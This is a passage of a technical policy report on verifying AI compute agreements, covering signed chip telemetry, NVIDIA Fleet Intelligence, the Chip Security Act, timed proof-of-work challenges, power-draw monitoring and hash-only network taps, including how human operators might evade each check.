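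The reading then needs a protected path from the sensor to the circuit that signs it. Ordinary performance counters are unsuitable because the user can reset them. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters, which are counters whose values the user cannot change and which reset only on permitted occasions. A protected path stops the operator from changing a reading on its way to the signer, but it cannot correct a reading that was wrong from the start. This limit matters more for power than for temperature. A temperature sensor sits on the die, so its whole path can stay within the silicon, where signals are hard to reach. The power reading starts at the shunt on the circuit board, and if somebody has tampered with the shunt, the chip signs a false value.

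To sign, the chip uses a pair of keys. It keeps the private key to itself, and the verifier looks up the public key in a registry:

signature = Sign(private key; chip number, time, readings)

Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If the operator changes a reading from 700 watts to 350 in transit, the signature no longer matches. O'Gara and colleagues recommend that the chip generate its own keys, because a factory that creates a key and copies it onto the chip has to be trusted to delete its own copy. Signing prevents forgery and stops one machine from posing as another. It fails completely if someone extracts the private key, because they can then sign any reading on any computer and the verifier will see nothing unusual.

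An operator could also record a month of validly signed readings from an idle chip and send them in during a training run. To prevent this, the verifier puts a nonce, a fresh random number, into each request, and the chip signs it along with the readings. According to Intel, NVIDIA's format uses 32-byte nonces, so a recorded answer has essentially no chance of matching a new request.

Even with a nonce, an operator can pause the work whenever a request arrives, and a chip that reports only its power at that moment will look idle. The chip can instead sign a running total of the energy it has used. If two totals taken 24 hours apart differ by about 60 megajoules, the chip averaged about 700 watts, whatever it was doing when the requests came. The chip could keep the total in a monotonic counter of the kind O'Gara and colleagues describe, which can only go up and keeps its value when the power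 is off. Flash memory is slow to write and wears out, so they suggest saving the total every hour or so, with a capacitor that holds enough charge to save it once more if the power fails.

The last thing to protect is the program that collects the readings, because the operator might replace it. The hardware therefore also signs a fingerprint of the program's code, which the verifier compares with the fingerprint of the version everyone agreed on. The program then runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. This prevents substitution but does not remove any bugs in the genuine program. TEEs also have a history of security flaws, and their makers did not design them to resist an owner with unsupervised physical access. Intel notes that the TEE on current GPUs relies on the TEE of the server's main processor to establish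 trust and to manage the data passing between them. A verifier who checks only the GPU's attestation therefore gets weaker assurance than one who checks both.

If every link in the chain is secure, the verifier knows that a particular genuine chip, running approved code, has just produced this reading, but not whether the sensor was accurate or whether every chip has reported.

Licensing could deal with chips that don't send reports. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip works only for a set amount of computation and then needs a new signed licence. A verifier could withhold that licence until it receives the chip's reports. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a processor they own. Licensing would be a large step for AI chips because a chip that stops without a licence has something close to a kill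 switch, and NVIDIA stressed when it announced its monitoring software in December 2025 that its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

### Secure meters and guarantee processors

O'Gara and colleagues catalogue components proposed at a workshop in August 2024. Their secure meters would measure things like arithmetic operations, memory traffic and data leaving the chip, and a TEE could read and sign the measurements. They suspect that a simpler design might be enough, pairing the meters with a small separate module that only stores keys, encrypts and signs. Engineers have a better chance of proving that such a module is free of known classes of flaw than they do with a TEE, which has to run arbitrary programs. A TEE's encryption may also slow AI work. Another option is a separate processor outside the accelerator, which would not slow the accelerator.

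Petrie and Aarne propose a complete system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Its main components are a guarantee processor, which monitors the accelerator and checks whether it follows the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the processor and accelerator from physical tampering. The guarantee processor can check the readings on site and report the result, so the verifier doesn't need to receive the readings themselves. For example, a developer could prove that a training run stayed under 10^26 operations without showing anyone the model. The rules can change after the hardware ships, provided enough of the parties named in advance approve the update.

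In the more ambitious version of flexHEG, the guarantee processor sits on the accelerator's data path and monitors the data going in and out. Verification then does not depend on the accelerator's own readings, so a trojan that corrupted the accelerator's counters would not corrupt the result. Petrie and Aarne think a third party might build this by replacing the network interface controller, the component that connects the accelerator to other machines. The design still requires trusting a second chip, which is why they want that chip's design to be open source and open to audit.

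Cost is the most poorly documented part of both proposals. Petrie and Aarne don't estimate what flexHEG would cost, but they give rough limits on the increase buyers might accept: 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases, 5 per cent if regulations require it and 20 per cent with high-level political backing. For a billion-dollar data centre, that is 10 to 20 million, 50 million and 200 million dollars. O'Gara and colleagues expect the extra parts to add little to the price of an already expensive chip, but they worry about false alarms. If each of 100,000 chips raised a false tamper alarm once in ten years, the operator would face about 27 alarms a day.

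The lead time depends on how much of the hardware has to change. Petrie and Aarne compare four routes.

| Route | Time to take effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New circuits in the chip or its board | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Needs the chip maker's help and does nothing for existing chips |
| A part added to existing accelerators | Shorter | An attacker may find it easier to disconnect |
| New firmware | Shorter still | Auditors may find it hard to check on a proprietary chip |
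| New software | Among the quickest | The operator can easily modify or replace it |

The figure for new circuits combines two estimates. Changing all the leading chip designs might take one to four years. After a new generation launches, the old one remains useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI that Petrie and Aarne use. Counted from December 2026, the two periods would end between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, because companies planned to build enormous data centres between 2025 and 2030 and might still be using them years later. New circuits cannot meet that date, so protection for the chips in those data centres would have to come from added parts or firmware.

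A guarantee processor added in a spare server slot could read the accelerator's memory directly, which NVIDIA's hardware allows. But the data would pass through several other components, so a sophisticated operator might be able to fake what the processor reads. NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode also currently blocks such access, so until NVIDIA changes it, a customer would have to choose between that mode and the guarantee processor.

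### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence signs

Fleet Intelligence, the closest product on the market to signed telemetry, became mandatory for some customers in late 2026. In November, NVIDIA was requiring cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol before they could become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, NVIDIA announced wider compliance programmes that require all neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to install the software. The purpose is to confirm the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls.

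The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is a small number, given that O'Gara and colleagues (2025) used 100,000 H100s as an example of how many a developer might use to train one frontier system. TechRadar adds that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties are. NVIDIA also gave no start date and no precise method for checking location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

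NVIDIA's technical documents show two separate streams of data, and the GPU signs only the one about its identity and integrity. Each GPU has its own key pair and certificates. The monitoring program requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, and the GPU signs them with a certificate that traces back to NVIDIA. The company's attestation service then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA created when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. According to NVIDIA, this happens once a day or on demand.

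The request can include a nonce. The monitoring program stores an internet address for obtaining nonces, which suggests that NVIDIA's service chooses them. This is the right arrangement, because a nonce that the operator chose would not prove that the response is fresh.

Temperature and power readings pass through the driver and NVML on the operator's server. NVIDIA's *Architecture* diagram adds a management tool, DCGM, between NVML and the monitoring program, but shows no step for signing the readings. The program identifies itself to NVIDIA with a token that it receives at enrolment and keeps in a local database. The token shows which account sent the data but not which GPU produced them. The program is an ordinary background service, so an administrator can stop it with one command, and its public source code would make a doctored version easier to write.

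| What NVIDIA's service receives | Where it comes from | Does the GPU sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the GPU | Key and certificate in the GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| State of firmware and configuration | Measurements by the GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Temperature, power and utilisation | Driver and NVML on the operator's server | No signing step in NVIDIA's documents |
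| "Compute zone" (a location group) | The customer assigns it | No |

Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, can send telemetry to the service but cannot use its attestation. The last row comes from NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, which describes how customers group their own machines by data centre, state or country. Tom's Hardware reports that NVIDIA has separately developed a way to estimate location from telemetry and network delays, but that it does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

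A GPU can therefore pass the integrity check while its reported temperature is false. This matters most for a limit on training, because only the unsigned telemetry would show the training.

Signing the chip's own readings looks like a smaller step from current hardware than building flexHEG. Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs already have a key, a certificate and a way to answer a nonce, but they lack a step that puts the power and temperature readings into the message they sign. If the part of the GPU that signs can also read the sensors, new firmware might be enough to add that step. The shunt would still be unprotected, and the signature would cover only a snapshot unless NVIDIA added a running total.

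### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act may soon give chip makers a legal reason to build some of these links. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by 11 November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, and that the Trump administration had discussed the bill's export-control measures with lawmakers without endorsing them. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed to be included in the final package. Eastland reported that the measure had changed little in the negotiations and that leaders expected to release the package within days. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

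Lawmakers had not yet published the final wording, which may address tampering. A summary of the House version in Asianet Newsable does not mention it. The summary lists location verification, diversion reports and a Commerce Department study of further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer. None of these provisions requires a chip to sign its temperature or power readings.

However, location verification does need much of the same technology. O'Gara and colleagues describe a method in which a server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the challenge, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The operator can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. The owner must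 not be able to read the chip's private key, because anyone who copied it to a second chip could keep that chip at the approved address and ship the first elsewhere. A chip maker that builds a well-protected key for this purpose has already done one of the harder parts of signed telemetry, and the Commerce Department's study would be an obvious place to ask for the remaining parts.

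## The case for testing an untrusted chip with timed tasks

Signed telemetry cannot be trusted if the signing key has leaked or a supply-chain insider has altered the sensor circuit. Monfared and colleagues therefore focus on their hardest case, in which both the host and the GPU may be compromised, and do not rely on the chip's readings. The verifier sends the GPU a task that needs a known amount of computing, checks the answer, and times the response on its own clock. A GPU that is already busy has less capacity for the task and finishes late.

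Timed tasks are useful because software can report a false temperature but can't produce the correct answer to a calculation unless some machine does the work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* objects that the tasks run on the operator's own untrusted hardware. That is true, but the verifier does not have to trust anything the hardware reports about itself. It does have to assume that nobody knows a much faster way to do the task and that the GPU under test is the machine doing it, and the second assumption is the less secure of the two.

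### Four tasks for different parts of the GPU

The simplest task is a hash puzzle like the ones bitcoin miners solve. A hash function turns any input into a number that looks random. The verifier sends a fresh random value, called a salt, and the GPU tries one input after another until the hash of the salt and the input falls below a target. Guessing is the only known method, so the time taken depends on how many guesses per second the GPU's threads make in total. The verifier can check the answer with one hash. Monfared and colleagues use Argon2id, a hash function that needs a lot of memory (1 megabyte per thread in their tests). The puzzle therefore loads the GPU's memory as well as its cores, and is hard to speed up with specialised chips.

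A verifiable delay function measures sequential speed instead. The GPU starts with a number g and squares it T times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number N. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra cores cannot speed up the chain. In a small example with g = 3, N = 77 and T = 3, the chain runs 3, 9, 4, 16. The GPU also supplies a short proof, which relies on splitting the exponent. Three squarings raise 3 to the power 8, and 8 = 5 × 1 + 3, so the GPU sends 3¹. The verifier then calculates (3¹)⁵ × 3³ = 6,561, which leaves 16 when divided by 77. With a million squarings, this check takes a tiny fraction of the GPU's computation. Anyone who knows the prime factors of N can skip most of the squarings, so the operator must not know them. To load the whole GPU, the verifier runs hundreds of separate chains at once.

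Neither task makes much use of the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices and do over 90 per cent of the arithmetic in a language model. To test these cores, Monfared and colleagues use a puzzle in which each guess is a large matrix multiplication. In their tests on an H100, the matrices had 32,768 rows and columns, so each multiplication took about 70 trillion operations. The verifier can check a product C = A × B without repeating the multiplication, by choosing a random list r of zeros and ones and comparing A × (B × r) with C × r. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one check and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. Five checks need about 2,000 times less arithmetic than the multiplication. Because of rounding errors, the verifier has to allow a small tolerance or use whole-number arithmetic. The verifier also needs a fast connection, because the answer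 includes the product matrix, which has about a billion entries and takes up at least 2 gigabytes.

The last task tests whether data is in the GPU's own memory. The verifier loads a large block of random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a hash that depends on the data and a fresh nonce. If the operator has moved the block to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the much slower PCIe link and answers late.

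### From answers to a verdict

For the three computing tasks, the verifier repeats one loop. It generates a random challenge, starts its timer, sends the challenge and waits. When the answer arrives, it checks that the answer is correct, subtracts an allowance for network delay and adds the remaining time to a running total. After n rounds it works out the mean and accepts the GPU if

mean round time ≤ 1/λmin

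where λmin is the required rate of completed rounds per second. If the verifier requires a round every 8.8 seconds on average, λmin is about 0.114.

Suppose an idle GPU makes 1,024 guesses a second at a hash puzzle, and each guess has a 1 in 8,192 chance of succeeding. It then needs 8 seconds on average to solve the puzzle. Individual rounds vary widely because past failures don't make the next guess more likely to succeed. The times follow an exponential distribution, in which the probability that a round takes longer than t seconds is e^(−t/8). About one round in twenty takes more than 24 seconds even on an idle chip, so a single slow answer doesn't show that the chip is busy.

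In an exponential distribution the standard deviation equals the mean, so the standard error of the mean over n rounds is 8/√n seconds. If hidden work makes the puzzle take 10 per cent longer, the mean rises from 8 to 8.8 seconds. After 25 rounds the standard error is 1.6 seconds, too large to distinguish the extra 0.8 seconds from chance variation. After 400 rounds it is 0.4 seconds, so the slowdown is two standard errors.

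| Increase in mean round time | Rounds until it equals two standard errors | Time at 8 seconds a round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 2 minutes |
| 20% | 100 | 13 minutes |
| 10% | 400 | 53 minutes |
| 5% | 1,600 | 3.6 hours |
| 1% | 40,000 | 3.7 days |

Setting the limit two standard errors above an idle chip's average time still makes a weak test. With a limit of 8.8 seconds and 400 rounds, an idle chip fails about once in 40 tests, but a chip slowed by exactly 10 per cent passes about half the time. Reducing both error rates to about 1 in 40 takes roughly 1,760 rounds, or four hours.

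Monfared and colleagues also give a version of the test that accounts for this noise by setting the limit from the chi-squared distribution, which lets the verifier choose the false-alarm rate. They recommend at least about 20 rounds. With 20 rounds and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the limit is 39 per cent above the required mean, so a chip could do a good deal of hidden work and still pass.

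The verifier can save time by making the puzzles easier, since the error depends on the number of solutions, not on how long each one takes. With puzzles a hundred times easier, 400 rounds would take 32 seconds. But each round would take only 0.08 seconds, so an unexplained network delay of 8 milliseconds would look like a 10 per cent slowdown.

The operator can also cheat the simple loop, because it leaves rounds with wrong answers out of the average. A GPU with half its capacity in use needs 16 seconds per puzzle on average. If the operator sends a wrong answer whenever 8 seconds pass without a solution, the remaining rounds average 3.7 seconds and the GPU looks faster than an idle one. Counting correct solutions over a fixed period, another test that Monfared and colleagues describe, prevents this. In an hour, an idle GPU would solve about 450 of these puzzles, give or take 21, and one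 slowed by 10 per cent would solve about 409.

Much of this trouble arises because the time needed to solve the puzzle depends partly on luck. Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022), in *SAGE*, timed a task without that luck on an A100. Their GPU computes a checksum over the program it is running, using 99 per cent of the chip's peak performance. The run took 0.4941 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.0009, or about 0.2 per cent. When they added a single idle instruction to the loop, the time rose to 0.4977 seconds, beyond their alarm limit. However, checking half a second of GPU work took 22 seconds on one server processor and 102 on another, whereas checking the puzzle takes a single hash. Ivanov and colleagues also put the verifier in a protected enclave on the same machine and assume that it knows the GPU's exact model and clock speed. The delay function is a compromise, since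 its times vary much less than the hash puzzle's and its proof takes little computation to check.

### Tests on real GPUs

Monfared and colleagues tried the tasks on two NVIDIA GPUs, the H100 and the T4, a small data-centre chip from 2018. They ran each task alone and then alongside language models of different sizes.

| Task | GPU | Competing language models | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|---|
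| Hash puzzle | T4 | TinyLlama (about 2 GB of GPU memory) and Qwen2.5-7B (about 9 GB) | Moderate delay with the small model, longer with the large one |
| Delay function | T4 | The same two and a Llama 2 model (about 12 GB) | Shifts with the model's use of the ordinary cores |
| Matrix puzzle | H100 | Models of several sizes | Longer delays with larger models |
| Memory test | H100 | Models up to Qwen2.5-72B | Late answers once the largest model displaced part of the test data |

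The memory test gave the clearest result. It used 60 gigabytes of data, and across 550 measurements the answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's memory than when it was on the GPU. That gap is large enough to detect without averaging over hundreds of rounds.

The hash puzzle gives coarser evidence. With 300 solutions for each competing model, the standard error is nearly 6 per cent, so two conditions must differ by about 16 per cent for the gap to reach two standard errors. These experiments show that a large model running on the same GPU delays the puzzle, but they provide little evidence about a small hidden job. Monfared and colleagues do not set formal thresholds or measure the rates of false alarms and missed detections, and they call their measurements heuristic indicators of use, not proofs.

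They also measured the tasks' overhead over ten minutes while a language model ran. The three computing tasks drew noticeably more power, took up memory and slowed the model's output. The memory test, which ran at random intervals of up to two minutes, had a negligible effect on power and speed but made 60 gigabytes of memory unavailable.

### Slow answers do not identify the work

A late answer shows that something else is using the GPU, which could be forbidden training, a chatbot serving customers, or a weather simulation. The competing jobs Monfared and colleagues describe were all language models running inference, which a rule about training would normally allow. Training would presumably delay the tasks too, but nothing in the results suggests that a verifier could distinguish training from inference by the delay.

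Timed tasks are better suited to enforcing a rule that chips stay idle than a rule against training. If a treaty required an operator to leave 10,000 GPUs unused, any persistent slowdown would count as a violation, whatever caused it. In a working data centre, the verifier would have to know how much slowdown the declared inference should cause, and the operator could free up capacity for training by secretly serving fewer customers than it declared.

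Cryptocurrency mining is an exception, because solving puzzles is the work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that proof of work could verify that chips are mining as declared, and hope that somebody will develop similar proofs for AI workloads. *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (2025) takes a step in that direction by adding noise derived from a random seed to two matrices that need multiplying anyway, and using the noisy product as the proof of work. A shortcut would require a faster way to multiply random matrices, which would be a major breakthrough. With this method, the puzzles could add very little computation, but training also consists largely of matrix multiplication, so it would produce equally valid proofs.

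An operator can pause the hidden job whenever a challenge arrives, as with signed snapshots of power. Only continuous computing tasks would prevent this, by using up the capacity the hidden job needs. The memory test is more robust because the data has to be in memory before the challenge arrives. Reloading 60 gigabytes over an H100's PCIe link takes about a second, which is too long to pass the test.

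Suppose the verifier waits a random time of up to 120 seconds between challenges, and the operator removes the data for the first 10 seconds after each one. The operator has a 1 in 12 chance of being caught each time, and about a 1 in 200 chance of escaping detection over an hour, or about 60 challenges. Removing only a tenth of the data would be safer, because fetching 6 gigabytes takes about a tenth of a second, a delay that a bad network connection might explain. A GPU that passes with 60 of its 80 gigabytes occupied also has 20 gigabytes free, so an operator could split a model across a thousand such GPUs and use 20 terabytes.

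### Answers from another machine

The operator could also send the challenge to another computer. Most computers would struggle to finish the tasks in time, because an ordinary processor lacks the memory bandwidth and tensor cores. Monfared and colleagues add a fingerprint based on tiny rounding differences between GPU models. It would expose a substitute GPU of a different model but not one of the same model, a case they treat as outside their threat model.

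For compute governance, it is a serious gap that a chip being tested can get help from other chips. An operator with 100,000 H100s has many identical chips to use, and using one 1,000 kilometres away adds only about 10 milliseconds to a puzzle that takes 8 seconds.

Challenging every declared GPU at the same moment would stop the GPUs from answering for one another. If an operator secretly trains on 100 of 1,000 GPUs and the verifier tests them one at a time, idle GPUs can answer for the busy ones. If all 1,000 challenges arrive together, the 900 free GPUs have to solve 1,000 puzzles, and the average time rises by 11 per cent. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 3 per cent, so one round would be enough to reveal the slowdown. But the operator could still use a smuggled, undeclared GPU to spend all its time answering challenges for a declared one.

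The same problem arises in testing small networked devices. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note that a device can easily defeat a test of whether it has filled its memory if it can get the answers from elsewhere. Earlier designs assumed that the device could get no outside help. Their test instead fills the memory with random data and then requests randomly chosen blocks in many quick rounds, each with a time limit too short for a message to reach a distant helper and return.

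A GPU version would need a trusted box very close to the chip, because a helper 100 metres away in the same hall adds only about a microsecond of delay. Ivanov and colleagues put the delay of the PCIe link at about half a microsecond. The quick rounds also work only for memory, where each answer is a simple lookup. They would not stop an operator from outsourcing a hash puzzle that takes seconds.

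### False alarms and lost computing time

Even if every operator were honest, a large fleet would produce many false alarms. If each of 100,000 idle GPUs took the 400-round test once, with the limit set two standard errors above the mean, about 2,500 would fail by chance. Raising the limit to five standard errors would reduce the chance of a false alarm to roughly one in a million per test, but detecting a 10 per cent slowdown would then take 2,500 rounds, or 5.6 hours.

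Running more rounds does not help the verifier tell hidden work from slowdowns that have an innocent cause. A GPU that lowers its clock speed by a tenth because the room is hot will solve puzzles about a tenth more slowly, just as it would if it were doing hidden work. The verifier would have to fix the clock speed or loosen the time limit, and a looser limit leaves more room to cheat.

A daily 53-minute test that occupies the whole GPU also takes up 3.7 per cent of its computing time. Across 100,000 GPUs, that equals the output of 3,700, and the operator would still have 23 unobserved hours a day on each one.

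### Adding a power meter

A trusted power meter on the GPU would help detect outsourcing, because it can show whether the GPU under test did the work. A meter alone limits hidden computing only weakly. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* reports that an A100 could do hidden work equal to at least 41 per cent of its capacity without exceeding the energy that an honest run might use. This is possible because the energy an operation uses varies about 13-fold with the number format and nearly twofold with the values being multiplied.

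In a timed task, the verifier chooses the computation and its deadline. A large matrix multiplication with 70 trillion operations would take between 77 and 154 joules, based on the energy per operation measured on an A100 for 16-bit numbers. Tests on a trusted GPU of the same model could narrow that range. If the right answers arrive on time but the meter shows much less energy than expected, another machine did the work. If the meter shows much more, something else was running on the GPU.

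A delay function might also provide the clock speed, which a power meter cannot measure and which affects the energy per operation. Each squaring takes a certain number of clock cycles, so a chain of squarings that finishes on time shows that the clock ran at or above a minimum speed during the test.

An operator could outsource the puzzle and run just enough training to draw the expected energy. To catch this, the verifier would have to check the pattern of the current as well as the total energy. Kimpson trained a monitor on the supply current of a GPU doing permitted work, and it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in several ways. Nobody has yet tried the monitor alongside timed puzzles. The recordings of permitted work would have to include the puzzles, because the monitor flags unfamiliar work.

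The verifier could also test the monitor with a timed task, by having the GPU run a short piece of real training and checking whether the alarm goes off. In one of Kimpson's experiments, faulty reference recordings produced a monitor that raised no alarms on permitted work and missed every hidden training episode. It flagged only 0.17 per cent of openly run training, so this test would have exposed it at once. However, the test would not catch every faulty monitor. When Kimpson slipped a small amount of training into the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of training that ran alone, but missed training that shared the GPU with inference.

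## The case for instruments outside the chip

A second GPU can answer a timed task, and a stolen key can sign a false reading. Both problems arise because the evidence comes from hardware that the operator controls. A verifier could instead use external instruments to measure the electricity, heat and data going into and out of the chips. Rival states could then check each other without trusting each other's chips, as long as both can inspect the instruments.

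*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, so that an operator who defeats one still faces the others. One layer relies on security features in the chip, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence). The other two use devices outside the chip, namely network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concentrates on the taps and recommends that researchers give very low priority to designing processors that two rival states could both trust.

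### An energy balance for a data centre

A meter on a data centre's supply cable measures the power drawn by all the equipment inside, so it can check the operator's whole account at once. As an illustration, if an operator reports 1,000 chips drawing 300 watts each, and the verifier estimates that everything else, such as cooling and networking, should draw 0.12 megawatts, the meter should read about 0.42 megawatts.

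expected power = 1,000 × 300 W + 0.12 MW = 0.42 MW

unexplained power = 0.62 MW on the meter − 0.42 MW = 0.20 MW

The missing 0.20 megawatts would run about 285 undeclared chips at 700 watts. If those chips needed cooling and networking in the same proportion as the declared ones, each would take 980 watts, and the gap would cover about 204 chips. The gap could also exist without any extra chips if the 1,000 declared chips each drew 500 watts, so the meter reading alone can't identify which part of the account is false.

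Rack meters help locate the discrepancy. If the declared chips are working harder than reported, their rack meters will read higher than expected. If the extra chips are in an unlisted room, the declared racks' meters will read as expected and only the facility meter will show the gap. Baker and colleagues suggest metering the unit that distributes power to each server. A meter close to the chips picks up less power drawn by other equipment, so the verifier has less to estimate and subtract. Metering every chip would be most precise, but it might mean redesigning servers to fit a device between each chip and its power supply.

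Coolant measurements can expose electricity that never passes through the meter. Baker and colleagues warn about hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and suggest comparing the power readings with the cooling equipment and the heat a site gives off. Suppose the operator runs the 285 extra chips from a hidden generator, so the meter shows the expected 0.42 megawatts. If all the heat leaves through one water loop at 10 litres a second, the metered power should warm the water by 10.0 °C, according to the equation used earlier for a single chip, but the water actually warms by 14.8 °C.

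### What an energy total leaves open

A 2 per cent error in the facility meter is 12.4 kilowatts, enough to hide about 18 chips drawing 700 watts each. A 10 per cent error in the estimate for other equipment would hide another 17. At a site a hundred times larger, the meter error alone would hide about 1,770 chips. Baker and colleagues are concerned with the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a meter with a 2 per cent error would be barely good enough at the larger site. Measuring for longer does not reduce the error if the meter always reads 2 per cent low.

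The balance also fails to expose an operator who reports the true total and lies about the work. If the operator admits to 500 watts a chip and says that customers are busy, the numbers add up even if some of the chips are training. The verifier then has to work out how much computing the energy paid for, which is difficult because chips may use anything from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their peak capacity. Baker and colleagues outline three methods:

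- The verifier counts the hours that chips were active and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. Work that took much longer than necessary is suspicious.
- The verifier estimates the number of operations from the power draw and compares it with the number that the declared work needs.
- The verifier checks whether the pattern of power over time matches the pattern that the declared work should produce.

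All three need calibration. The first could raise a false alarm about an honest operator with inefficient software, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier might help such operators make that software more efficient.

Energy use alone gives a poor estimate of how many operations a chip has performed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculates that, in the worst case, even a perfect meter on an A100 could fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a faster format. If the verifier can also rerun the declared work under known operating conditions, and other restrictions apply, the limit falls to 5.9 per cent, which in a 100,000-chip data centre is still the capacity of 5,900 chips.

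Matching power patterns has done better in tests. Kimpson ran the supply-current monitor continuously on one H200 GPU that alternated between training and permitted inference. It detected all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The verifier needs temporary access to the operator's hardware to make the reference recordings. When Kimpson left the idle GPU out of these recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of idle time, an error that a verifier would notice.

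A single meter for the whole facility might also detect training. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. In simulations with no attempt at disguise, it found at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector, and a battery large enough to smooth the site's power draw would erase the signal.

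### Network taps that send out only hashes

Power use shows how hard the chips are working, while network traffic can show what they are working on. A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Operators would object to giving a foreign government copies of their models and their customers' conversations, so in Cankaya's design the tap sends out only hashes of the data.

1. A splitter in the optical fibre sends a copy of the traffic to the tap. The tap hashes each group of data packets without interpreting the contents.
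2. The verifier receives and stores the hashes. Any later change to the data would change its hash, so the operator can't rewrite the record.
3. The operator keeps the data, or a way to reproduce it exactly, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic contained.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed computing room on its own site.
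5. Computers in that room repeat the work and report whether it followed the rules.

The operator has to make sure the verifier's tap isn't being used to spy, so a second splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends out. The operator recalculates the hashes to check them. The tap might still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To remove any such message, the operator converts the outgoing light to an electrical signal and back, then sends it on in batches. A third splitter returns a copy to the tap, so the verifier can check that the operator did not change the hashes on the way. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which Cankaya cites, presents a tap in which processors that are not mutually trusted double-check the hashes.

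Taps are harder to place for training than for inference. According to Baker and colleagues, links between individual chips carry around a terabyte a second over proprietary hardware, and links between servers around 100 gigabytes a second. Even at the lower rate, a tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds. For inference, Cankaya avoids the busiest links by tapping the connection that carries prompts and answers to and from a group of a few hundred chips. A large training run may need a perimeter around the whole cluster, or taps that can handle the heavier traffic inside it. To analyse encrypted traffic, the verifier also needs the operator to provide the keys.

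An operator could also bypass the taps by sending data out by radio or along the power lines. Cankaya proposes shielding, filters and jamming, and considers it realistic to hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But the same channel could carry about 125 characters of text a second, enough for a covert chatbot.

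### Recomputing a sample of the work

The hashes prove what data crossed the cable, but the verifier has to repeat calculations to check whether the declared model and inputs produced that data. For inference, the verifier reruns a random sample of prompts. For training, Baker and colleagues suggest picking two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) and repeating the training between them.

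A small sample can be enough. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 3,000 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsifies 0.1 per cent of the records. This holds for a data centre of any size, but in one with 100,000 GPUs, 0.1 per cent of the work is the output of 100 GPUs.

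Cankaya would put at least three small clusters in the sealed room, each with its own supply chain: one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result leaves the room unless the clusters agree. The heavy arithmetic can still run on an untrusted GPU. A small trusted computer gives the GPU the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer so that the GPU can't copy it, then compares the two answers.

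Rounding is a complication because computers that add the same numbers in different orders get slightly different results. Cankaya's solution has the operator log the details that determine the order, such as the hardware model, the software version and the number of requests processed together. Another machine can then reproduce the rounding exactly, as Cankaya has demonstrated with Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

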